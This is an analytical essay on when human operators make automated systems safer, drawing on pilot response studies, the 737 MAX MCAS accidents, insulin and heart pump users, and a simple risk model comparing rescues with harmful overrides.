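Experiments can partly show whether a crew will act in time. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments on how people detect failures in automated systems. In one, from 1997, Beringer and Harris put 24 pilots in a simulator and gave them four malfunctions, from obvious to barely visible. The reported times measure how long pilots took to first respond to or recognize a malfunction.

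| Malfunction | Fastest pilot | Slowest pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft rapidly | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Runaway pitch-down | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Nose drifts by 0.2 degrees a second | 0.3 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Attitude indicator slowly drifts | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

In a general aviation study of pilots with between 290 and 10,000 hours of experience, every pilot reacted to a sharp roll within five seconds. When an instrument drifted, one pilot took 13 seconds to react and another took more than four minutes. One pilot took nearly 16 seconds to react even to a runaway pitch-down, which is hard to miss. A two-person airline crew may well do better, but a designer who wants to cover nearly all pilots has to plan for the slow end of the range rather than the average.

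In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues compared an autopilot that stopped controlling the aircraft during the final approach with one that slowly steered it off course. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot stopped and 5 of 216 when it steered off course. Without a caution light, they took almost 16 seconds on average to detect that the autopilot had stopped, compared with 7 seconds to detect that it was steering off course. Some pilots who noticed a failure misidentified it or disconnected the wrong part of the autopilot. A caution light reduced the number of misses, so it is an inexpensive way to make pilots more reliable.

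Professional pilots can also be very good monitors. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 of them land a simulator in zero visibility. The pilots caught every failure in the part of the task that the autopilot was flying, but missed some in the part they were flying by hand. Experiments with simpler tracking tasks found the opposite, and Gawron considers the research sparse and contradictory.

A manufacturer cannot look up a response time, either. According to Cardosi and colleagues, the more specific a finding is, such as a time in seconds for a particular situation, the less it applies elsewhere. To learn how a crew will respond to a failure, the manufacturer has to present a crew with that failure and all its accompanying effects, which Boeing did not do for one system on the 737 MAX.

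### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737 and redesigned engine housings. Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. To counter the effect, the company made some aerodynamic changes and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing first intended MCAS for medium to high speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

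The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US accident investigator, describes how the original version of MCAS worked. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser manually.

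Boeing did consider that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classified the hazard as "major" in normal flight, on the assumption that pilots would respond in time. According to the NTSB, the company assumed that:

- a crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure;
- this would take no exceptional skill or strength;
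- the pilot would act immediately to relieve the increased force on the controls;
- the crew would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorised in training.

"Immediately" was not defined in seconds. FAA guidance on flight tests contained the same assumption, and Boeing used all four assumptions when assessing flight controls on its other models. Boeing reasoned that continuous nose-down movement would look like a runaway stabiliser, a failure with a known procedure that includes using the cutout switches.

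The company also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it was interested in the response to MCAS regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a false sensor reading. The test therefore left out several things that the crews would later face:

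| What the pilots experienced | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Turning trim wheel, heavier controls, nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

### Three crews and the same kind of fault

Three crews met this failure in service, and one survived. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook from liftoff until the end of the flight. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this and several more inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost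 at once, and turned the trim off again. The crew went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and flew on to land using manual trim.

The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and another warning light to an engineer. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, the sensors still disagreed by about 20 degrees. A different crew had the same shaking column and conflicting readings, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew trimmed it back up. They extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 more times. The crew countered each input, but not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died.

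Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive. In it, the agency added the symptoms of a false sensor reading to the runaway-stabiliser procedure and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, 59 degrees above the right. The control column shook, and the instrument readings disagreed. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain partly countered it. He fully countered a second input, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which left them pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs half a minute before the crash, so somebody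 had probably turned the trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

### Pilot performance or fault model?

Pilot performance explains some of this. Boeing had assumed that pilots would carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first unwanted movement. The NTSB concluded that the crews' responses differed on all three flights and that none matched this assumption. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches before they had brought the aircraft back into trim, and then seem to have reversed the step despite the FAA's directive. The first Lion Air crew showed that pilots could recover, but they needed several activations to understand the problem.

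Three crews are too few to establish a failure rate of two in three, and what they had in common is more useful evidence. A single faulty sensor both triggered MCAS and set off the alarms that made MCAS hard to recognise. This is a common-cause failure, because one event disabled the automation and made the crew less able to act as its backstop. Boeing had tested how crews responded to the effect of MCAS activating, but without the sensor fault that triggered it. Its test crews therefore faced one problem, whereas the real crews also had a shaking column and two pairs of instruments that disagreed. According to research that the NTSB cites, competing alerts can overload pilots and narrow their attention, which delays their response or directs it at the wrong problem. Pilots also have much less chance to practise for emergencies than for normal flight.

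The pattern of the failure may also have misled the crews. Boeing expected them to recognise *continuous* movement as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots used the trim switches, and started again five seconds after they let go, so each correction would have seemed to work.

In the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), safety researcher John McDermid points out that the pilots did not know MCAS existed at the time of the first accident. He argues that MCAS was in effect an autonomous system because it made decisions about stalling without involving the pilots. A person needs knowledge and time to take over from such a system. McDermid also applies the ethical principle that "ought" implies "can", so if safety depends on pilots overriding MCAS, its designers must make sure that the pilots are able to.

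Boeing's optimistic assumption about the crew left a weak safeguard in place and also made the unreliable automation acceptable. Because Boeing expected pilots to deal with the hazard, it classified the hazard as "major" and had to meet only the requirements for that class. Under the current rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. A version of MCAS that acts on one sensor could meet that rule only if somebody assumed that the crew would step in.

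Boeing's assumptions did comply with the regulations and FAA guidance, and the NTSB addressed its recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to require Boeing, and then the makers of every other US-certified airliner, to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure. It also asked for better tools to test assumptions about pilots, and for systems that show a crew which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that there was no method for evaluating the probability of human error with a given design, and that even the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The NTSB saw a similar confusion in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew of an Airbus A330 work out that the airspeed probes had become blocked.

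The NTSB based its account on the preliminary accident reports, so some details of what the crews did could change. Its main criticism does not depend on those details, because it concerns which tests Boeing did and did not run before the aircraft entered service.

At the FAA, one group of staff judges whether an aircraft is safe, while the standardization board decides what training its pilots need. Cardosi and colleagues report that several bodies, including the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined the certification of the 737 MAX in 2019, saw a need to integrate the two more closely. The separation is risky because engineers may assume that pilots know a procedure or a system without anyone checking that the training covers it.

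### What has changed since

Boeing added layers of protection to the software. In November 2020, the FAA approved the modified aircraft and new pilot training, which allowed US airlines to fly the plane again. The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its provisions appear in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* and the next section.

The Act will require manufacturers to show that they have used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond, based on tests, analysis or other technical validation and on the scientific consensus in human factors. This requirement takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues further regulations that the Act calls for.

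Since 27 December 2022, the FAA may not certify a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew to prioritise their actions. Applications from before 27 December 2020 are exempt. The deadlines for the 737 MAX depend on when the FAA certifies one version, the 737-10. One year after that certification, newly built MAX aircraft must have FAA-approved safety enhancements. Three years after it, nobody may fly a MAX without them.

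Congress also addressed manufacturers' commercial incentive to describe the crew's task as simple, since an aircraft is easier to sell if the buyer's pilots need little retraining. The U.S. Code now forbids manufacturers to offer rebates tied to the amount of pilot training before the FAA has set the requirements, or to make promises about training without a clear disclaimer. It also requires the FAA to review their training proposals independently.

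The FAA's 2024 guidance on 25.1309, the first new version since 1988, carries out the Act's instruction to make manufacturers document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. It lists sensors that feed several systems as a possible common cause of failure, and notes that the overall number of failures may affect how well a crew performs. Both points closely fit the MCAS accidents. But the guidance is voluntary, because a manufacturer may propose another way of complying. When checking whether a crew will respond, the manufacturer may also assume that the indications are fully available apart from the failure they report. This assumption is reasonable for a broken pump, but less so for a fault that makes several instruments wrong at once.

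Test pilots are a poor sample of the people who will fly the aircraft, and the choice of pilots for evaluations is changing too. According to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the standardization boards must now include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers. Manufacturers have been working on the same problem. GAMA (2023) sorted the human-factors recommendations from the MAX reports into twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, response times and representative pilots. The industry guidance that followed, GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), covers how many pilots to use and how to vary their backgrounds.

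On 25 June 2026, the FAA announced a revision of its standards for new airliners, mainly to speed up certification, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*. One item deals with propeller aircraft, where pulling a power lever too far back in flight can be dangerous. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports that the aircraft would need a way to stop the crew from moving the lever below flight idle in the air, unless the FAA has certified it for such use. Such a barrier works whatever the pilot's experience, and nobody has to estimate how often pilots would make the error.

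### One pilot awake

Long flights today carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which a flight would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA says that this would require a level of safety equal to or higher than today's, with help from measures such as an advanced cockpit that reduces the pilot's workload.

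Rutten and colleagues at the Dutch and German aerospace research centres studied whether that is achievable. They combined reviews of earlier research with interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, in which one pilot was away for up to 150 minutes. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety cannot currently be demonstrated.

A second pilot is hard to replace largely because of what they do unprompted. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the error came to light only after the other pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Software might cross-check predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who can question any decision. They also judged that current sensors cannot detect a pilot's incapacitation as reliably as a person can, especially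 if it is partial. A program that looks for illogical inputs is of little use during cruise, when the pilot may have no inputs to make. Better medical examinations would not solve the problem either, because they cannot predict more than half of cases of incapacitation.

Waking the other pilot takes time. Grogginess after sleep can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. Under current guidance for short cockpit naps, a pilot sleeps for no more than 45 minutes and then waits another 20 before taking control. In the experiments, the procedure barred the waking pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to follow when something had gone wrong. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask, and the resting pilot would first have to wake up and understand the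 situation. Healthy pilots also go to the toilet about every two hours, and a pilot alone at the controls cannot leave.

Some of the evidence was positive. Crews who had just cut short a rest period handled an engine fire as well as those who had not. But the study had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

Better evidence could change the finding of "cannot be demonstrated". The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they plan to build, so the study could not test whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. The economic case is also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expect costs for new equipment and training, and no clear savings unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours.

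EASA had already put off its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). In June 2025 the agency concluded that it needs more research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend single-pilot flying on large airliners, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, went further in a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency, arguing that automation can support two pilots but cannot make up for the absence of one, and doubting that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level.

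Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, but their disagreement can partly be tested. A manufacturer could build a monitor and measure whether it detects a collapsed or confused pilot within the 90 seconds that a colleague takes. Testing a replacement for cross-checking would be much harder, because the errors most worth catching may be ones that nobody thought to include in the test.

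## How does an inexperienced patient differ from a pilot?

The maker of an automated insulin pump can assume far less about its users than a cockpit designer can about pilots. Pump users range from one-year-olds, whose parents operate the device, to people in their seventies, and they use it because they have diabetes, not because they were chosen for their skill.

### From the sensor to the dose

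The sensor measures glucose under the skin and estimates the level in the blood. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton explain in *Closed-loop therapy* (2025), a review of the available systems, that an algorithm on the pump or a phone uses these readings to adjust the flow of insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. One of the systems, the Omnipod 5, predicts glucose levels for the next hour and delivers tiny doses of insulin as needed to keep them on target. The insulin enters the body through the infusion set.

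All the approved systems still need the wearer to announce meals, usually as grams of carbohydrate. The system uses this to calculate a mealtime dose of insulin, called a *bolus*. In Loop, an open-source system, the wearer also sets the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. A wrong ratio makes the dose wrong at every meal until somebody corrects it, while a mistyped meal affects only one dose.

The systems still help. In the main trials, they increased the share of time that a person's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL (*time in range*) by 7 to 15 percentage points, without a significant increase in low glucose.

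*Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* compares the need for safety in an artificial pancreas with that in aircraft and chemical plants. The greatest short-term risk is low glucose, which comes mainly from too much insulin or from exercise. High glucose, from too little insulin or a faulty infusion set, causes harm over a longer time. The comparison works well for the hardware, since all three have sensors, a controller and an actuator. But the operator of a chemical plant, unlike the patient, is outside the process being controlled.

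### Body, sensor, actuator and operator

Control engineers call the thing they control the *plant*. Beneyto, Puig and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*, point out that a person with type 1 diabetes is both the plant and one of its operators. In their experimental system, the patient is a sensor when announcing a meal or exercise, and an actuator when eating carbohydrate on the controller's recommendation.

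The patient's job as an actuator matters because a pump that holds only insulin cannot raise glucose. It can stop delivery, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working. If glucose is falling fast, the patient needs to eat.

Patients also maintain the equipment. They change sensors, choose where to place the infusion set and diagnose problems, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*.

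Each role adds faults to the fault model. A patient may misjudge a meal, or may not eat the recommended carbohydrate because they forget or worry about gaining weight. Beneyto and colleagues, who designed software to detect such faults, also include unexpected responses by the body. An illness, for example, can change how much insulin a person needs without anyone making an error. But the controller may be unable to distinguish an illness from an unannounced meal, because both produce glucose readings that do not match the prediction.

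### How often patients get it wrong

In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, 19 people with type 1 diabetes made 114 estimates of the carbohydrate in meals. The estimates were wrong by an average of 28 grams, or 55%, and about two in five were wrong by 20 grams or more. *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients* cites research in which errors of 10 grams made no significant difference to glucose after a meal, while errors of 20 grams made control worse.

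A few very bad guesses, wrong by as much as 200 grams, raised the average error. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, an error of 200 grams would change the dose by 20 units. People guessed too low in 61% of cases, which leads to high glucose rather than the more immediate danger of low glucose.

Experience helps patients count carbohydrates. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* notes that people make larger errors with big, complex meals, especially if they have weak numeracy or little experience. But *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* also lists fear of low glucose as a cause of error. Lessons in counting will not help someone who enters too few grams because they are afraid of an overdose.

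The wearer may also forget the mealtime dose altogether. Up to half of adolescents omit or delay doses for meals or snacks, according to Royston and colleagues. *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* followed children as they moved from a pump without closed-loop control to automation in the evening and at night, and then to automation around the clock:

| Phase | Days with at least one missed mealtime dose | Time in range |
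|---|---|---|
| No closed-loop control | 12% | 54% |
| Evening and night only | 15% | 63% |
| Around the clock, early | 16% | 67% |
| Around the clock, late | 22% | 67% |

The operators became less reliable while the results improved. Families may have learned that the pump would make up for a missed dose. But the children also grew older during the study, and some may have taken over dosing from their parents, so automation may not be the cause. The differences between children were much larger than the change over time. One child missed a dose on 1% of days and another on 84%, so a system designed for the average child would not suit either of them.

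Patients also ignore alarms. In the survey described earlier, more than a third of automated-delivery users said they often or always did. Patients can turn the automation off as well. The MiniMed 770G, for example, has an automatic mode and several manual ones, according to *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems*.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough measure of how much the automation runs. For the median user, Loop was adjusting the insulin at least 83% of the time. The people in the study had gone to the trouble of setting up the system themselves, yet the median user may still have been without automation for up to four hours a day. Some of that time was probably due to lost connections rather than a decision to switch Loop off.

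### Detecting a failed infusion set

An infusion set can fail because its tube slips out of the skin, insulin leaks, or the tissue around it has thickened. The pump still records the insulin as delivered, but glucose does not respond as expected. People commonly change the set every three days, but it can fail sooner.

In *Real-time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, Howsmon, Baysal and colleagues (2018) tested an algorithm that looks for this mismatch. Nineteen people used an artificial pancreas at home for two weeks and wore each infusion set for up to seven days. The algorithm detected 22 of 25 failures (88%) and raised 0.22 false alarms a day, or about one every four or five days.

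Even at that low a rate, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, because real failures are also uncommon. If all 19 people completed the two weeks, they would have had nearly 60 false alarms and 22 correct ones, so about three alarms in four would have been false. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, with fresher infusion sets.

The algorithm could detect a failed set but not replace it. In the trial, clinicians contacted the patient after an alarm, confirmed the failure and gave instructions for changing the set. The 88% is therefore the chance of detecting a failure, and the chance of repair also depends on the patient. If a patient at home ignored one alarm in three, the alarms would lead to repairs in only 59% of failures. Howsmon and colleagues also warn that people who rely on automated delivery may be slower to act when a device stops working.

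### A fault that disables its own backstop

Someone with a blocked infusion set can usually still think clearly, at least at first. But low glucose can leave a person confused, unconscious or unable to make decisions, as Halis Kaan Akturk, a diabetes specialist at the University of Colorado, says in Healio's *Q&A* (2025). A patient who serves as the backstop for low glucose may therefore be unable to respond to it.

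This is a common-cause failure, like the one caused by the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX. The link is more direct for the pump wearer, because the system being controlled is the operator's own body. Training cannot remove this link, because a wearer who knows what to do about low glucose may be unable to do it once glucose is low enough.

The problem is worse during sleep. Schultes and colleagues gave insulin to 16 patients with type 1 diabetes and 16 healthy volunteers while they slept, lowering their glucose over an hour to about 40 mg/dL, far below normal. Only one of the patients woke up, whereas the healthy volunteers were much more likely to. *Awakening from Sleep and Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, a commentary on the experiment, suggests that a weaker release of stress hormones is probably why the patients didn't wake. It also mentions the "dead in bed" syndrome, which one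 hypothesis attributes to a fatal heart rhythm caused by low glucose at night together with undetected nerve damage.

The high-dependence formula used for nuclear operators assumes that the second safeguard fails about half the time when the first has failed. In this experiment, it failed for 15 of 16 patients. However, the experiment had no audible alarm, so it measured only the body's own warning. An alarm would wake some sleepers, and a partner or parent might wake others.

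Patients cannot rely on other people to notice low glucose either. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, a 2010 study by the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation found low glucose on 8.5% of nights. The episodes lasted 81 minutes on average, and patients, relatives and carers failed to notice almost half of them. The study predates the wide availability of automated delivery, so its figures indicate how well people manage without it.

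An awake patient may have hours to respond to slowly rising glucose, so a safety case can give some credit for that response even if it gives none for the response to a severe low at night.

### Changing a heart pump's controller at home

The HeartMate II is an implanted pump that helps a weak heart circulate blood. A controller outside the body runs it through a cable called a driveline, and each patient has a spare controller. To switch to the spare, the patient or a carer has to connect the driveline to it fully and quickly, because the patient's blood flow depends on the pump.

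In March 2014 the manufacturer, Thoratec, warned of deaths during exchanges of a newer model, the Pocket Controller. Its safety notice, *URGENT* (2014), reports four deaths among 2,142 patients. Another five patients temporarily lost consciousness or had other symptoms of poor blood flow. Two of the patients who died were alone and, contrary to the instructions, had not contacted the hospital first.

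Thoratec found no controller that had failed to meet its specification. It thought patients and carers had probably been unable to complete the connection in time, and pointed to their training. Eight of the nine patients had learned on an older controller. New patients had several weeks of intensive training before they left hospital, but those who switched models typically had only a short session at a clinic.

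The figures are hard to interpret. Four deaths are 0.2% of the patients, but calculating a human error probability requires the number of attempts. If one patient in ten had tried an exchange, the death rate would be about 2% per attempt. The "eight out of nine" figure also means little if most of the 2,142 patients had switched from the older model. If few had, it suggests that old habits or poor retraining made the task more dangerous.

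The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall HeartMate II System Controller* (2014) lists a different cause, "Device Design". The two explanations are compatible, because a connector may meet its specification and still be too difficult for a frightened person who is about to faint. As with low glucose, the emergency disables the person who has to deal with it.

Deaths continued, and by 2017 the company had received 70 reports of trouble during controller exchanges outside hospital, including 19 injuries and 26 deaths, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Abbott-Thoratec Issues Recall For HeartMate II LVAS Pocket System Controller* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review's *Abbott recalls heart pump controller following 26 patient deaths* reports that the FDA advised doing exchanges quickly and in hospital, because they can be a serious challenge for elderly or untrained patients. These two conditions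 conflict when a controller fails at home, because getting to hospital takes time.

This time the company changed the device, providing new software and hardware to make the exchange easier. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall HeartMate II Left Ventricular Assist System (LVAS)* (2017) describes these changes and again lists the cause as design. MD+DI (2017) reports that the update also removed noncritical alerts from the patient's controller and left them for the doctor to see at the next appointment. That may have spared some patients a risky exchange they did not need.

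### Pilot and patient side by side

The table compares an airline pilot with a person who has recently started using a medical device at home.

| | Airline pilot | Inexperienced patient |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Has to qualify, and can fail | Has the disease |
| Training | Long, with regular checks | Varies from weeks to a short clinic visit |
| Practice | Rehearses emergencies in a simulator | Practises routine tasks daily, emergencies rarely or never |
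| Attention | Flying is the job | The device competes with work, school and sleep |
| Time available | Often seconds or minutes | Seconds for a heart pump, sometimes hours for high glucose |
| Colleagues | A second pilot, and controllers on the radio | Perhaps a partner or parent, often nobody |
| Fitness when needed | Usually rested and healthy | The fault may cause confusion or unconsciousness |
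| Freedom to quit | Can report unfit or change jobs | Can give up the device but not the disease |

Patients have some advantages over pilots. A patient whose glucose is rising slowly may have much more time to respond than a pilot with a runaway stabiliser. Patients also get more practice at routine decisions. Someone who eats three meals a day makes over a thousand dosing decisions a year, and a sensor records the result of each one.

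The last row affects design in a way the others do not, because an airline can keep a tired or poorly trained pilot out of the cockpit. Nobody takes over for a patient who is exhausted, ill or fed up, and the alternative to a badly operated pump may be insulin injections that the same exhausted person has to manage. A maker therefore has to compare the patient's use of its device with what the patient would otherwise do, as well as with ideal use.

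### Expert patients and pilots with diabetes

Many patients become experienced. They also know things the device cannot measure, such as when they are catching a cold or about to eat an unusually heavy meal. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* reports on a "Boost" mode that lets the user tell the algorithm to deliver more insulin. During eight weeks of home use, children and adults spent no more time with low glucose on days when they used Boost than on other days. This suggests that they used it sensibly, but they presumably chose days when they needed extra insulin, so the result does not mean that Boost would be safe on other days.

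Some patients have gone further and built the automation. Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop in 2015, and its users set it up themselves with an iPhone, a pump and a small radio link. Lum and colleagues followed 558 new users for six months, including children whose parents ran the system. Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. Severe lows, in which people are too impaired to treat themselves, fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years.

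That tenfold fall probably exaggerates the benefit. The earlier figure relied on what participants remembered from the previous three months, whereas the researchers reviewed each event reported during the study. Some people may also have started using Loop because they had just had a few bad months, and the study had no control group.

These were also unusual patients. About 86% had at least a bachelor's degree, or had a parent with one, and 70% of those who gave their income lived in households earning $100,000 or more. Their average long-term glucose level was already better than the usual target, which only about a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes in the US and Europe reach. The analysis left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they supplied too little data, and those left out may have had more trouble with the system. The study is good evidence that some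 patients can safely run a system they have set up themselves, but it provides little evidence about the average patient.

Expertise also takes time. In the interview study *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease*, one Loop user says he spends much less time on his diabetes than before. The title quotation describes the work that replaces it, which is keeping the sensors, software and connections running.

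Pilots vary too, as the two Lion Air crews showed. Fortune (2018) describes a 2014 study by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, in which pilots of highly automated aircraft could mostly still monitor instruments and fly by hand but had more frequent and serious problems navigating and recognising failed instruments.

A few people are both pilot and patient. Since 2012, Britain has certified selected commercial pilots who use insulin, and the FAA has done so since November 2019. Under the British protocol, which Diabetes on the Net describes, pilots test their glucose before a flight and every hour during it. They must also be able to feel when their glucose is low, which doctors check every six months. The protocol's "green" range is about 90 to 270 mg/dL, with a top well above the usual upper limit of 180. This allows somewhat high glucose during a flight to avoid lows that could disable the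 pilot.

The FAA requires applicants to use a glucose sensor for at least six months beforehand. They must wear it at least 90% of the time, and their glucose must be in range at least 70% of the time and below range less than 4% of the time. Healio reports that six such pilots at Akturk's clinic averaged 88% of the time in range when they were certified and 89% a year later. None had a severe low. Akturk says pilots never miss their appointments and have to meet the criteria to keep their jobs.

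Six pilots are too few to reveal a rare event, and the FAA had already selected them for good control. But their results suggest that a patient can be a very reliable operator when, as in aviation, patients are selected, checked often and given a strong reason to comply. A pump maker cannot impose those conditions on its customers. A patient whose glucose is in range only half the time would fail the FAA's test, but may need the pump more than any of the six pilots.

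## When does a human backstop make a system safer?

A human backstop does not always make a system safer, even when the operator is as reliable as the pilots who fly while using insulin. A person who can take over when automation fails can usually also interfere when it is working, so whether the backstop helps depends on how often each happens.

### Rescues and harmful overrides

Let p be the chance that the automation fails on a given occasion. Let r be the chance that the person then rescues the situation, and c the chance that the person harmfully overrides automation that is working. Without the person, the risk of an accident is p. With the person, it is

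p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

The first part covers failures that the person does not rescue, and the second covers accidents that the person causes. The person makes the system safer only if rescues are more common than harmful overrides, that is, if

p × r > (1 − p) × c

The values below are invented to illustrate the formula. Risks are accidents per million occasions.

| Operator | p | r | c | Risk without the person | Risk with the person |
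|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 100 | 2 |
| Patient | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 100 | 1,050 |
| Pilot with better automation | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1.01 |

The pilot cuts the risk about fiftyfold. The patient rescues half of all failures but still makes the system about ten times as dangerous, because the automation works 9,999 times for every time it fails, and the patient can interfere each time it works. Teaching the patient to rescue every failure would lower the risk only from 1,050 to 1,000. Cutting harmful overrides from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would lower it to 60, which is better than the automation alone.

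All three probabilities have to be measured per the same unit, such as per adjustment or per day. A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes about 105,000 adjustments a year, so a wearer who makes one harmful override a year has a c of about 1 in 105,000 per adjustment. Comparing that with a daily failure rate would make the wearer look much safer than they are.

The rule that gives an airline crew's action full credit or none deals mainly with r. Data on c are probably harder to find, since few people investigate a needless override that ends well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, does include the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight can reduce.

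### When one error costs more than the other

The inequality treats all accidents as equally bad. If an unrescued failure has severity A and a harmful override has severity B, the person helps when p × r × A is greater than (1 − p) × c × B. For the patient in the table, an unrescued failure has to be more than 20 times as bad as a harmful override for the person to help.

Some unneeded overrides may well be less dangerous than the failure they were meant to correct. An unneeded snack raises glucose for a while, whereas an untreated low can be fatal. But an unneeded dose of insulin can be as dangerous as the failure it was meant to correct. The same patient could therefore be a useful backstop when the remedy is food and a harmful one when it is insulin.

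Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, apply this kind of expected-value reasoning to a related choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method needs the chance that each will miss a failure, the chance that each will raise a false alarm, the probability of a failure in the first place, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. In the simplest case, a detector's expected cost per occasion is

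(chance of failure × chance of a miss × cost of a miss) + (chance of no failure × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

and the designer picks the detector with the lower total. When failures are rare, the second part can dominate even if each false alarm is cheap. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A regulator might want one because an average can hide a small chance of a disaster that nobody would accept.

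### Better automation needs a better backstop

The person stops helping when the two sides of the original inequality are equal, at p = c/(r + c). That is about one failure in a million occasions for the pilot in the table and about one in 500 for the patient. So the patient makes good automation less safe, but would be a useful backstop for a crude system that fails once in a hundred occasions.

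As automation improves, the person has fewer failures to correct but just as many chances to interfere. In the last row of the table, the automation is a hundred times as reliable and the pilot is unchanged, so the pilot goes from providing a fiftyfold improvement to making the system slightly less safe. To provide a fiftyfold improvement again, the pilot would have to make harmful overrides a hundred times less often, at a rate of about one in 100 million.

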